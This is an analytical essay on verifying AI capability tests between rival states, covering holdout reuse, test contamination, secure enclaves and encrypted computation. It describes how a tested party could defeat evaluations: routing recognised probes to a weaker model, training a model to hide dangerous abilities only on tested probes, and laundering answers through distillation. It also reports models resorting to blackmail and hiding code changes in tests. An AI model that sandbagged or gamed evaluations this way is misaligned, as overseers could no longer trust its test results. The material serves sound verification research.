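The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated random data with 10,000 variables and labels unrelated to any of them, so no method could really predict the labels more than half the time. They built a predictor from the 500 variables that seemed most useful, checking each against a separate set of 10,000 examples, known as a *holdout*. The finished predictor scored over 63% accuracy on the same holdout but did no better than chance on fresh data.

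A tested party that cannot see the probes has a harder task than Blum and Hardt's cheater, because it can only submit whole models and see their results, not choose an answer for each question. How fast it learns about the probes depends on how much the verifier tells it. A total score on 1,495 probes has 1,496 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 1496$, or about 10.5 bits, while a list of which probes the model failed carries up to 1,495 bits.

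Dwork and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the tested party has received $k$ bits in all, it can have received at most $2^k$ different messages, and so can have responded with at most $2^k$ different models. For any one model chosen without knowledge of the probes, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is misleading by more than a margin $\tau$. Multiplying by the number of possible models gives

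$$\Pr(\text{misleading score}) \le 2^k \cdot 2e^{-2\tau^2 n}.$$

With $n = 1{,}495$ and a margin of 10 percentage points, the second factor is about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. The table gives the number of results a verifier can release before the bound for the next test exceeds 5%.

| What the verifier releases after each test | Bits per test | Results it can release |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on each probe | up to 1,495 | 0 |
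| Exact total score | 10.5 | 3 |
| Total rounded to a whole percentage | 6.7 | 5 |
| One overall pass or fail | 1 | 37 |

At six versions a year, a verifier that released exact totals could use one set of hidden probes for four tests, or eight months. If it released only a pass or fail, the same set would last for 38 tests, or more than six years. If it released an exact score for each of the five hazard areas, the guarantee would end after one test. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the tested party makes perfect use of every bit, so the probes would probably stay useful for longer. It also covers only what the scores reveal, so it would no longer apply if the probes themselves leaked even once.

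### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout that releases results from hidden data only when the analyst's own result needs correcting. The analyst first measures a result on data it can see freely. A program called Thresholdout then compares this with the result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it only confirms the analyst's figure. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden result with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget of $B$ corrections. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot locate it exactly.

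The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, all of $m$ answers are within $\tau$ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided the number of hidden examples is at least some constant times

$$\frac{B \ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

The hidden data can support a huge number of honest checks because $m$ appears inside a logarithm. Only the corrections use up the data quickly. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their random-data experiment with Thresholdout, the false 63% result no longer appeared.

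The proof also works if the first estimate comes from somewhere other than visible data. A tested party could therefore state what its model should score. The verifier could then test the model on hidden probes and reply only "confirmed" unless the claim was clearly wrong. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a later method that gives only yes-or-no answers and allows a wider range of questions about the data.

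Blum and Hardt's Ladder suits a series of attempts to beat a record. Let $L_t$ be the error rate of the $t$th submission on the hidden questions and $R_{t-1}$ the best rate announced so far. If

$$L_t < R_{t-1} - \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a fixed step, the organizer announces $L_t$, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old record. The record can fall by a step of $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so contestants receive few new numbers however often they try. For a suitable $\eta$, the announced record is within roughly $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the best submission's true error rate, with high probability, after $k$ submissions. On an ordinary scoreboard, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the rankings hardly changed.

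The Ladder is weaker against a contestant with several accounts because each account gets its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A state could exploit this by submitting models through several companies and pooling the results, so the verifier should treat the state as one contestant.

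These methods are designed for many more attempts than a treaty would involve, and their guarantees can require very large tests. Buchsbaum and colleagues use related mathematics to show that a verifier can pass or fail roughly $n^2$ models with $n$ hidden probes, even if each developer has seen all the earlier verdicts. But by their formulas, the verifier would need more than a million probes to have a 90% chance of correctly judging every model that is 20 points above or below the pass mark. For six tests a year on 1,495 probes, releasing one rounded score or a single verdict is simpler and more useful.

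A verifier can keep a full record of the results and limit what it tells the tested party, but a dispute may force it to reveal more. If it announces that a model has broken the agreement and the rival denies this, other states will want to see the evidence. The most convincing evidence would be the probes and the model's answers, but the verifier cannot reuse probes it has published.

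## How much a tested party gains from probes it has seen

A promise to delete probes costs the verifier almost nothing, while a copy of the weights, an enclave or a steady supply of new questions is expensive. That expense makes sense only if the host has much to gain by breaking its promise. A self-interested host keeps its word when $pL > G$, where $G$ is this gain. If old probes hardly help the host on the next test, $G$ is small and even weak deterrence may be enough, but deterrence will probably fail if they let the host choose its next result.

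A state could easily afford to train a model on the probes it has kept. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters in use and $D$ is the number of tokens. Suppose 1,495 probes and their answers come to 1.4 million tokens, and the host trains a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 100 copies of them. With 49 billion parameters in use for each token, that takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A GPU that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 29 hours, which costs a little over $100 at $4 an hour. Even if the real cost were a hundred times higher, it would be very small for a state.

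### Four uses for a kept probe

A host can most simply use probes it has seen by training its next model on them, paired with whatever answers it wants the verifier to see. In the power-grid test, the host could train the model to name the planted flaw or to miss it.

The host can also infer from the probes what the verifier is looking for and train its model on similar material. For example, its engineers could plant flaws in hundreds of other control programs.

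A filter that recognizes probes leaves the model as it is. The host converts each kept probe into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with every new request. If $u$ and $v$ are two embeddings, their similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The server sends any request that scores above a chosen threshold to a weaker model. A low threshold catches reworded probes but also gives some ordinary users worse answers, which matters less for a military model than for a commercial one.

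Finally, the host can train the model to hide a dangerous ability only where the verifier tests it. The training data pairs the probes the host has saved with failed answers, and other dangerous tasks with good answers so that the ability survives elsewhere. Unlike a filter, this training changes the weights, so the ability stays hidden on those probes even when the verifier receives its own copy of the model.

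Volkswagen's software, which Bucknall and colleagues use as a comparison, recognized the official emissions test and suppressed emissions while it ran. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the inputs the software monitored precisely matched the parameters of the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the company could not have predicted tests so accurately without knowing the procedure in such detail.

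The comparison with Volkswagen fails in three ways. The emissions test followed a fixed procedure, so knowledge of it stayed useful for years, whereas a verifier can change its probes. Anyone could also buy one of the cars and measure its exhaust on the road, but a verifier may have no access to a rival's model outside the test. Finally, the cars could control their emissions and did so during tests, while a model that has memorized answers may lack the ability it appears to show. Volkswagen's software is therefore a better guide to how a state might conceal a dangerous model than to how a developer might inflate a weak one's score.

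Researchers have studied exposure to test material in general, not what a rival does with a saved log of a verifier's probes. In their experiments, they put the test material into the training data themselves. Most of these experiments measure how much ability scores rise, but a state under a limit on dangerous abilities would want its model's scores to fall.

### Training on the exact questions

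In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies, so they could isolate the effect of the number of copies.

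With up to 10 copies of the test in the training text, scores stayed near those of models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies, as measured by the drop in their loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct next token. Even one copy brought almost every model's loss on the test below the researchers' estimate of what unlimited training on clean text could achieve. That estimate extrapolates a long way from small models, but it suggests that a single exposure lowers a model's loss without noticeably raising its score.

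The models had learned very little mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04% at every reported dose. But the clean models could hardly solve any of the problems either, so the experiment could not show whether a capable model would learn something useful from them. A verifier therefore can't conclude from these results that rewriting its probes is enough. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that memorization and real reasoning may interact differently in the largest models.

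Memorized answers were also fragile. Let $\ell_t$ be the loss on the $t$th token of a solution. The chance that the model reproduces all $T$ tokens is

$$P(T) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t\right), \qquad \ell_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model and the dose. If $E$ is above zero, every token carries a minimum risk of error, and long solutions soon become very unlikely. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If $\alpha$ exceeds 1, the total loss stays finite and the model can recite solutions of any length.

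Raising the temperature roughly divides $\alpha$ by the temperature. Going from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 at high doses and about 2 at low doses. A verifier can therefore look for memorization by asking for long answers at a high temperature. But the host can ignore the requested temperature on its own servers, so the check is more reliable on a copy that the verifier runs.

Later training weakened the effect. Adding fresh text diluted the copies, and training on MATH's separate training set made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized. A host that wanted to keep the benefit would add the probes near the end of training. An accidental leak early in training may do much less harm.

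### Training on similar material

Rewriting old probes protects less against a model that is already capable. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the data used in the later training stages of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, for *semantic duplicates* of test questions, which have the same content but different wording. They then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models further on natural and artificial duplicates.

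The models also improved on questions from the same test whose duplicates they had not seen, but not on related tests. At realistic rates of contamination, duplicates helped on these questions about as much as exact copies, or more. Material that merely had a similar embedding did not produce the gain. So the host needs more than a list of the verifier's subjects to benefit in this way. A log of complete probes gives it the content it needs to make duplicates.

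This weakens the case for relying on single-use probes alone. If a verifier retires the probes it has sent but draws the next set from the same stockpile, the new probes are unseen questions from the same test, and Spiesberger and colleagues found improvement on such questions. Changing the kind of question should help more than drawing another sample from the same stockpile.

Chatbot Arena offers a larger example of training on a test's typical questions. On this public website, users submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models, whose developers receive many of the prompts. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of the training data that came from the Arena. The rest was other instructions, mathematics, code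 and multilingual tasks.

They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, by having GPT-4o compare its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
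| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena data more than doubled the win rate, and most of the gain came with the first 30%. The MMLU scores fell slightly, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to the Arena. One multiple-choice test is weak evidence for this, since the Arena data could have taught the model to write better answers without teaching it more facts. The data could also have taught the model a style that GPT-4o prefers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena.

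Some of the gain may also have come from repetition. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% counting near-duplicates. A careful verifier would avoid such accidental repeats, but several experts writing about the same few hazards may come up with similar questions.

A developer can benefit from Arena prompts without training on them directly. Singh and colleagues point out that the developer can use the prompts to decide how much mathematics or code to include in training, or to generate artificial prompts in the same style. It can also test many versions and keep the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta on the Arena in one month before the release of Llama 4.

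Choosing the highest-scoring version helps the host even if all versions are equally good. With 27 equally capable models, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true score, or 2.6 percentage points on a test of 1,495 probes that each model passes half the time. This advantage disappears on fresh probes because it came from luck on the old ones. If the versions differ in ability, the advantage can carry over, and the host can search for a version that does badly at the tasks the verifier cares about.

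Given the stakes, Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers use Arena data to gain an advantage, but they document no instance of it. Researchers also gave OpenAI millions of test samples through ChatGPT, which created an opportunity but does not show that OpenAI deliberately exploited it. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro do not settle the matter either. The experiments show what a host could gain from test data, but not how often developers use it this way.

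### Passing on the answers without the questions

An agreement might let inspectors search a new model's training data for the verifier's old probes. *Distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, could defeat this check. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025) trained a "teacher" model on the questions and answers of the science test GPQA Diamond. They then trained a "student" model, which never saw the GPQA questions, on unrelated medical exam questions with the teacher's outputs as a guide.

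The student learned by reducing a combination of two errors,

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{soft}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{hard}}$ is the student's error measured against the correct medical answers, $L_{\text{soft}}$ is the difference between its outputs and the teacher's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The teacher's outputs include a score for every possible answer, and these scores reflect some of what the teacher learned from GPQA.

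A very small student, a two-layer version of the language model BERT, scored 73.9% on GPQA. Without the contaminated teacher, it scored 25.8%, which is close to chance. With reading-comprehension questions instead of medical ones, the score was still 69.2%. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.1, which gave the teacher little influence, the student reached about 48%. In another run, each student became the teacher of the next, and the fifth generation still scored 72.2%.

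These results are striking for small models that choose among fixed answers, but larger students gained less. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 39.4% after learning from a contaminated teacher of the same size. Mansurov and colleagues do not give a score for that model without contamination, so it is unclear how much of the 39.4% came from the teacher. They also did not test models that write long answers, which a power-grid task would require.

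Training data that contains no probes does not prove that the host discarded them. The inspector would also need the history of every model whose outputs contributed to the training. Developers often use one model to train another, so contamination could spread this way unintentionally.

### Whether good behavior carries over

Exposing some probes might benefit the verifier. If a developer trains on safety probes and its model becomes safer everywhere, the verifier can no longer rely on those probes, but the rival's model is safer. That could justify protecting the probes with only a simple promise, or even publishing them, so it matters whether the training carries over to situations outside the test.

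*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes an experiment on a model of 7 billion parameters that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The researchers trained it further on examples that followed a written set of principles, leaving out one category of safety questions. The model then gave significantly fewer harmful answers in that category than before. But the set of principles that worked best on familiar questions did not always work best on unfamiliar ones.

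Training closely modeled on the test has worked less well. Anthropic has a test in which a model working as an agent can resort to blackmail. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test reduced the blackmail rate significantly but did not improve behavior on a separate set of automated checks. In a more technical post, Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Anthropic was acting honestly and found the problem because it had kept other tests separate, but a verifier whose only probes were in the host's log would have seen an improvement.

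Anthropic had more success with training that looked nothing like the test. Documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved behavior across the separate checks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt to shape behavior by training a model on documents between its initial and final training. The documents affected behavior in situations close to their content, but had less effect in situations further from it. When the model was tested as an agent, documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI led to similar results, and neither set of results differed from those of a model with no extra training. OpenAI presents these findings as early and thinks other methods might work better.

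These results suggest that how much a developer benefits from keeping the probes depends on what it teaches the model, and that the probes are most useful for the narrow kind of training that carried over least. Even good training may leave gaps. A later post on Anthropic's research blog reports that, after the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail test, newly written scenarios still revealed concerning behavior, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

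A verifier can check how far an improvement extends by holding back tests that differ from the training material in scenario, domain or format, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) does. All of these tests must examine the same failure, because teaching a model not to seek power gives no reason to expect that it will also resist planted instructions. For the power-grid test, a new scenario could be a different grid operator's software, a new domain could be a water system, and a new format could be a running network instead of a folder of files.

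These tests would be harder to pass by memorizing, but they do not fully solve the problem of deliberate suppression. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, making evaluations robust against models trained to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. It is also hard to verify that no such training took place while keeping the developer's methods private.

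### Openness and the gains from revealing less

Publishing a test lets outsiders find its mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used public scoring program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct, and they worked with the program's developers to fix the error. Mansurov and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU, in which other researchers found many faulty questions. If a secret test had such errors, a state could wrongly accuse its rival, and the rival could not examine the evidence.

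Bucknall and colleagues find this argument compelling but think there are other ways to earn trust. An independent body could accredit evaluators after examining their work, or evaluators could publish their less sensitive tests and keep those that involve national security private. Two rival states would struggle to agree on an accrediting body. Publishing retired probes would be easier and would let others check the verifier's past work, but it would also reveal the probes to developers that had not yet seen them.

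Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), show mathematically why an evaluator may get better models by revealing less. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all tasks that matter, $f(\theta)$ the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ the importance of that task to society. The evaluator wants a model with a high value of

$$u_E(\theta) = \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mu(f)\, f(\theta),$$

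but it knows only some of the tasks. The developer, which wants the highest published score, may know of others.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to prepare its model for anything else. Suppose the evaluator has thought of attacks on power grids and banks but not on water systems. The developer will then prepare its model only for grids and banks. If the evaluator instead keeps the tasks secret and chooses one at random after the developer has finished its model, the developer has to guess. It may assume that the evaluator has also thought of water systems and prepare for those too.

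Let $\tilde{\pi}(f)$ be the developer's estimate of the chance that task $f$ will appear. Truong and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{\theta} u_E(\theta) - u_E(\theta_M) \le 4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde{\pi}),$$

where $\theta_M$ is the model the developer chooses and $B$ is the most that a score on any task can vary. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 if the developer's expectations match what matters to society and 1 if they have nothing in common. Since the loss on the left can never exceed $B$, the bound is informative only when the distance is below one quarter. The evaluator therefore gains most from secrecy if the developer is well informed and expects the evaluator to be well informed too.

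Repeated tests erode this advantage. A score from one random task is very noisy, so the evaluator will want to use $k$ tasks per round, and the developer sees all of them afterward, much as a host with a query log would. After $t$ rounds, under favorable assumptions about the developer's starting beliefs, the bound becomes

$$\frac{4B\,kt}{kt + |\mathcal{F}|}.$$

With 400 possible tasks and eight per round, the test stops being informative after 16 rounds. In a simulation based on questions from an existing knowledge test, the evaluator could reverse this loss by finding and adding neglected kinds of task. Adding more questions of the old kinds would not have done so, because the developer had learned to expect them.

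Truong and colleagues assume that the developer wants high scores and the evaluator wants broad ability, whereas a rival state under a limit wants to score low and keep the ability. Keeping the probes secret can still help. If the state does not know which dangerous tasks the verifier will choose, it has to suppress performance on all the likely ones, and the more widely it does so, the more it risks damaging abilities it wants to use. Seeing old probes reduces that risk because the state can suppress less.

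The argument also assumes that the developer commits to a model before the evaluator picks the tasks. A rival that hosts the model on its own servers can switch models after the probes arrive, so keeping the probes secret before the test has little value unless something prevents the switch.

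## Whether an enclave can be trusted between rival states

An enclave keeps a verifier's probes secret only if the company that runs the machine and the company that made the chip do not work together against the verifier. Businesses that rent computing can usually accept this assumption, since the two companies have different owners and would both lose customers if caught. Between rival states, the operator may be a government, which may also have power over the chip maker.

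### Power over the chip maker

The enclave trials of 2024 and 2026 used chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies. Suppose China wants to test an American model on a server in Virginia. The owner of the weights, the operator of the server and the maker of the chip would all be subject to American law. If the US government ordered them to cooperate, the enclave would protect China's probes no better than a promise not to look at them. If the server were in China, Chinese engineers could open it and American officials could pressure the chip maker, so both sides would have reason to distrust it.

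The chip maker could fake an enclave without touching the server. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the origin of the chips' keys the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) Anyone who has a copy of a chip's signing key, or can certify a new one as the manufacturer does, can sign a statement that approved software is running in an enclave when there is no enclave. The other side would then encrypt its secrets for a machine that does not protect them. Gloria Z cites no case of a chip maker doing this for a government, but considers it plausible when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake.

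Inspectors can look for altered chips by taking some apart. Suppose the two sides buy 100 chips, ten of which the maker has secretly altered, and take apart 20 chosen at random. They have about a 90% chance of opening at least one altered chip, though they still have to recognize the alteration. But if the maker has only kept a copy of a key, inspection won't reveal it, because the chip itself is normal.

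China could insist on using its own chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists Huawei among the companies that have built or announced enclave features for AI chips. But the United States would then have to trust a Chinese manufacturer.

Gloria Z suggests reducing the maker's power over the keys. A chip can derive its key from tiny random differences from manufacturing, so the maker never has to generate one. An attestation could also require several keys held by different parties. For example, a server could contain one security chip from each country, and neither side would send its secrets until both chips had signed. Neither government could then forge an attestation alone. But a second signature does not stop the main processor from leaking the data it handles, so both sides would also need to examine that processor's design. Engineers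 have published open designs for small security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and some commercial products already include such designs. The makers of the much larger chips that run AI models still keep their designs secret.

### TEE.fail and the chip makers' reply

*TEE.fail*, published by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a machine could break the guarantees of current Intel and AMD enclaves. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. A state could have paid either price, so it matters more for a treaty that the attack worked on recent chips with all their security updates installed. The researchers could also pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs with no protection.

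A tested party that did this could read the probes, and the verifier's checks would not detect it. In the power-grid test, the verifier would send its folder of program files and its scoring rule to what looked like a genuine enclave. A verifier that hosted the machine could obtain the weights in the same way.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Customers must therefore trust whoever runs the data center. The security expert Schneier (2025) disagreed in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In his view, an enclave is meant to separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it.

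The chip makers had disclosed this limit in technical documents before the attack. But a rival state that hosts the machine has unlimited time with it, and the manufacturers do not claim to protect against that. Scher and Thiergart had already pointed out that NVIDIA did not design its enclave features to withstand advanced physical attacks.

A software update cannot repair the chips already in use. Intel has indicated that it cannot fix the weakness by updating the processor's internal code, and in September *TEE Anchor* (2026) still described a hardware change as necessary. Many enclave operators have instead begun to check where a machine is. Some let users confirm that an enclave is in a guarded cloud data center, or accept only processors known to be in one. Trail of Bits reports that Meta also had to add controls on which processors its private AI service for WhatsApp would trust.

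These checks make sense for a customer who trusts the owner of the building, but if a verifier's rival owns the building, the verifier gains nothing from confirming that its probes went there.

Guards would not stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone can extract the secret used to derive the signing keys of AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Two states could avoid those chips, but they could not assume that a locked room would make any other generation safe.

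### Software flaws and their repair

Even with sound chips, mistakes in the enclave's software can expose a probe. Meta had plenty of money and strong reasons to secure WhatsApp's private AI service, but Trail of Bits found other flaws in it besides the unmeasured configuration files. The service trusted the firmware to report which security updates it had, and a compromised version could falsify that report. The attestations also contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who had broken into an enclave once could have reused its attestation and keys to impersonate it indefinitely.

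Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits concludes that the faults lay in how Meta had built and deployed the system. It also concludes that enclaves can protect private AI services if developers get hundreds of details right.

A small program that two states wrote for a single test might have fewer flaws than Meta's software. But Meta hired the auditors to find flaws and then fixed what they found. If a state's expert found a flaw in the shared program, that state might keep it secret and exploit it. Each side would therefore have to find every exploitable flaw by itself, and would never know how many it had missed.

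### Where the machine should stand

Physical access makes an enclave much easier to break, so each side wants the machine in its own country. If the tested party hosts it, that party could uncover the verifier's probes or forge the results. Hosting it in the verifier's country could instead let the verifier copy the model's weights, which can't be undone.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site evaluations but consider them unfeasible at present, and warn that remote evaluations are exposed to theft by states. They discuss outside evaluators of commercial models in general. Between two rival governments, either arrangement would require one side to make a concession.

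A third country could host the machine instead. In the simplest version, both sides would hand their material to a trusted institution there, which would run the test and report the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says it would be extremely difficult to find or create a body that all major powers would trust in such a role. A neutral government's intelligence service might want the weights, and either rival could bribe or threaten the staff.

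With an enclave, the two sides would not need to trust the third country as much, because its staff would have to break into the machine to learn anything. Neither rival would have the machine on its own territory, so attacking it would require the host's help or a break-in. This arrangement would restore some of the separation between operator and tested party that the 2026 Gemini trial lacked, but it would not reduce the chip maker's power.

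The two sides could also guard the machine together, wherever it is. Baker and colleagues describe a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides secure physically. The verifier supplies and operates the computers in an inner room. The tested party controls an outer room, where it blocks unapproved wires and radio signals, limits how much data leaves, and searches people on their way out.

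In such a building, the tested party's engineers never touch the computers that process the probes, and the verifier's engineers have no approved way to remove the weights. The searches would have to catch a memory card the size of a fingernail, since one can hold a terabyte and DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up roughly 800 gigabytes. Baker and colleagues accept that someone might bribe a guard, but point out that a developer already runs this risk in its own data centers.

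A joint building would still be on some state's territory, and that state could send soldiers in. The verifier's staff should therefore be able to switch the computers off quickly, since an enclave's processor destroys its memory key when the enclave stops. An attacker would then have to break in while the test was running and prevent anyone from cutting the power.

Scher and Thiergart add that in a data center both sides trust, inspectors could retrain the model or examine its internals. This would be complicated to arrange in an enclave, where both sides must approve every program in advance. But the owner could still bring the wrong model, so the data center protects secrecy better than it prevents substitution.

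### Enclosures that reveal or resist tampering

A *tamper-evident* enclosure shows afterward that someone has opened it. It might be a server case with a seal that nobody can replace without leaving a mark, watched by cameras that both sides have checked. This is quite useful to a verifier, which can retire the probes it used and discard the result if it finds a broken seal. It is less useful to the model's owner if the weights have been stolen, because detecting the theft doesn't undo it.

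Inspection is much easier for a test than for an agreement that covers whole data centers. If inspectors check 50 of 1,000 sealed servers at random, they have a 95% chance of missing a single server that has been opened. A test may need only one or two servers, so inspectors from both sides can check every seal before and after each use.

A *tamper-proof* enclosure is meant to prevent the theft. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a case with an extra processor that handles all the data going in and out. The processor's design would be open source, so both sides could inspect it. If sensors detected an attempt to open the case, a circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs attestations. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit would be separate from the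 extra processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The enclave's case would have to withstand a state that could buy many copies and practice breaking into them. The designers do not claim that such a case exists, and they expect early versions to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, with a makeshift system that erases the memory if someone tries to get in.

### Disagreement over what to build

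Scher and Thiergart are the most optimistic about using enclaves for tests. They describe secure methods for basic evaluations as "nearly solved in theory" but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a state. They expect that trustworthy tests could take several years to arrive if those chips have unfixable flaws. Until then, they would use inspectors or a data center that both sides trust. They also mention that a state could steal its rival's model and test it without permission. TEE.fail, which came after they wrote, gave much stronger support to their doubt about the hardware.

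Baker and colleagues are more pessimistic about the chips. They think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and that without a major effort the chips will probably have design flaws that can't be fixed. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and related security technologies, and NVIDIA's statement that it had no program for paying outsiders who report flaws. They would rely more on separate monitoring devices and trusted clusters, which engineers can design for security without slowing down the AI chips. But they allow that existing chips may be secure enough.

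*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that today's hardware is inadequate but proposes keeping the protection close to the chip, inside the new enclosure. Its authors are confident that some version is feasible and estimate that a very high standard could take several years to reach. They designed the proposal and so have an interest in its success, though they openly discuss its weaknesses.

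These studies mostly address larger problems than a single test. Baker and colleagues consider agreements that cover thousands of AI chips running for months. They calculate that replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so insecure chips would be very hard to replace. Sixteen GPUs, enough to hold DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, would cost $480,000 at that price, so a state could replace them every year. For the same reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that even a small number of prototypes could support internationally verifiable evaluations.

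Gloria Z expects commercial demand for private AI services to pay for much of the necessary work, and considers the security problems numerous but fixable. The argument is reasonable for software errors, which also hurt ordinary customers. It is weaker for defenses against a state that has the machine in its own building because, as Gloria Z acknowledges, a company gains little from protecting its product against such an extreme opponent.

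### Calculating on hidden data

Cryptographers have developed ways to compute on secret data without a trusted chip. With *secure multi-party computation*, each side keeps its own computer in its own country, and the two computers exchange messages that look random. The two sides would no longer have to agree on where to put the machine, and neither would have to trust a chip the other had chosen.

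A common method splits every secret number into two shares. To hide $x$, its owner picks a random number $r$, keeps $r$ and sends the other side $x - r$. The arithmetic wraps around at a large fixed number, like hours on a clock, so each share alone reveals nothing. The tested party splits its weights this way, and the verifier splits its probe.

To add two secret numbers, each side simply adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder. Before the test, the two sides prepare random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$, all of them split into shares so that neither side knows them. To multiply $x$ by $y$, they reveal only the differences $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$. Then

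$$xy = c + db + ea + de,$$

and each side can calculate its own share of the result. The differences reveal nothing about $x$ and $y$ because $a$ and $b$ are random and the two sides use them only once. A language model needs billions of multiplications for every token, so the two computers have to exchange a great deal of data even when they combine many multiplications in one message.

*Homomorphic encryption* needs much less communication. It allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If $E(x)$ is the encrypted form of $x$, and $D$ is decryption, then

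$$D(E(x) \oplus E(y)) \approx x + y, \qquad D(E(x) \otimes E(y)) \approx xy,$$

where $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ are operations on the encrypted numbers. The results are approximate in the version that researchers use for language models. Each multiplication also uses up part of a limited allowance, so the computer must regularly refresh the encrypted numbers with a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*. Functions other than addition and multiplication have to be replaced by polynomials that behave almost the same way.

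Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) suits a test on the host's own server. The verifier encrypts the probe, the host runs the model on it, and only the verifier can decrypt the answer. The verifier can let the host log every request, because the host can't read the requests unless someone breaks the encryption. However, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user performs the model's first step, looking up a list of numbers for each token. A host that used this system would have to give the verifier that part of its model.

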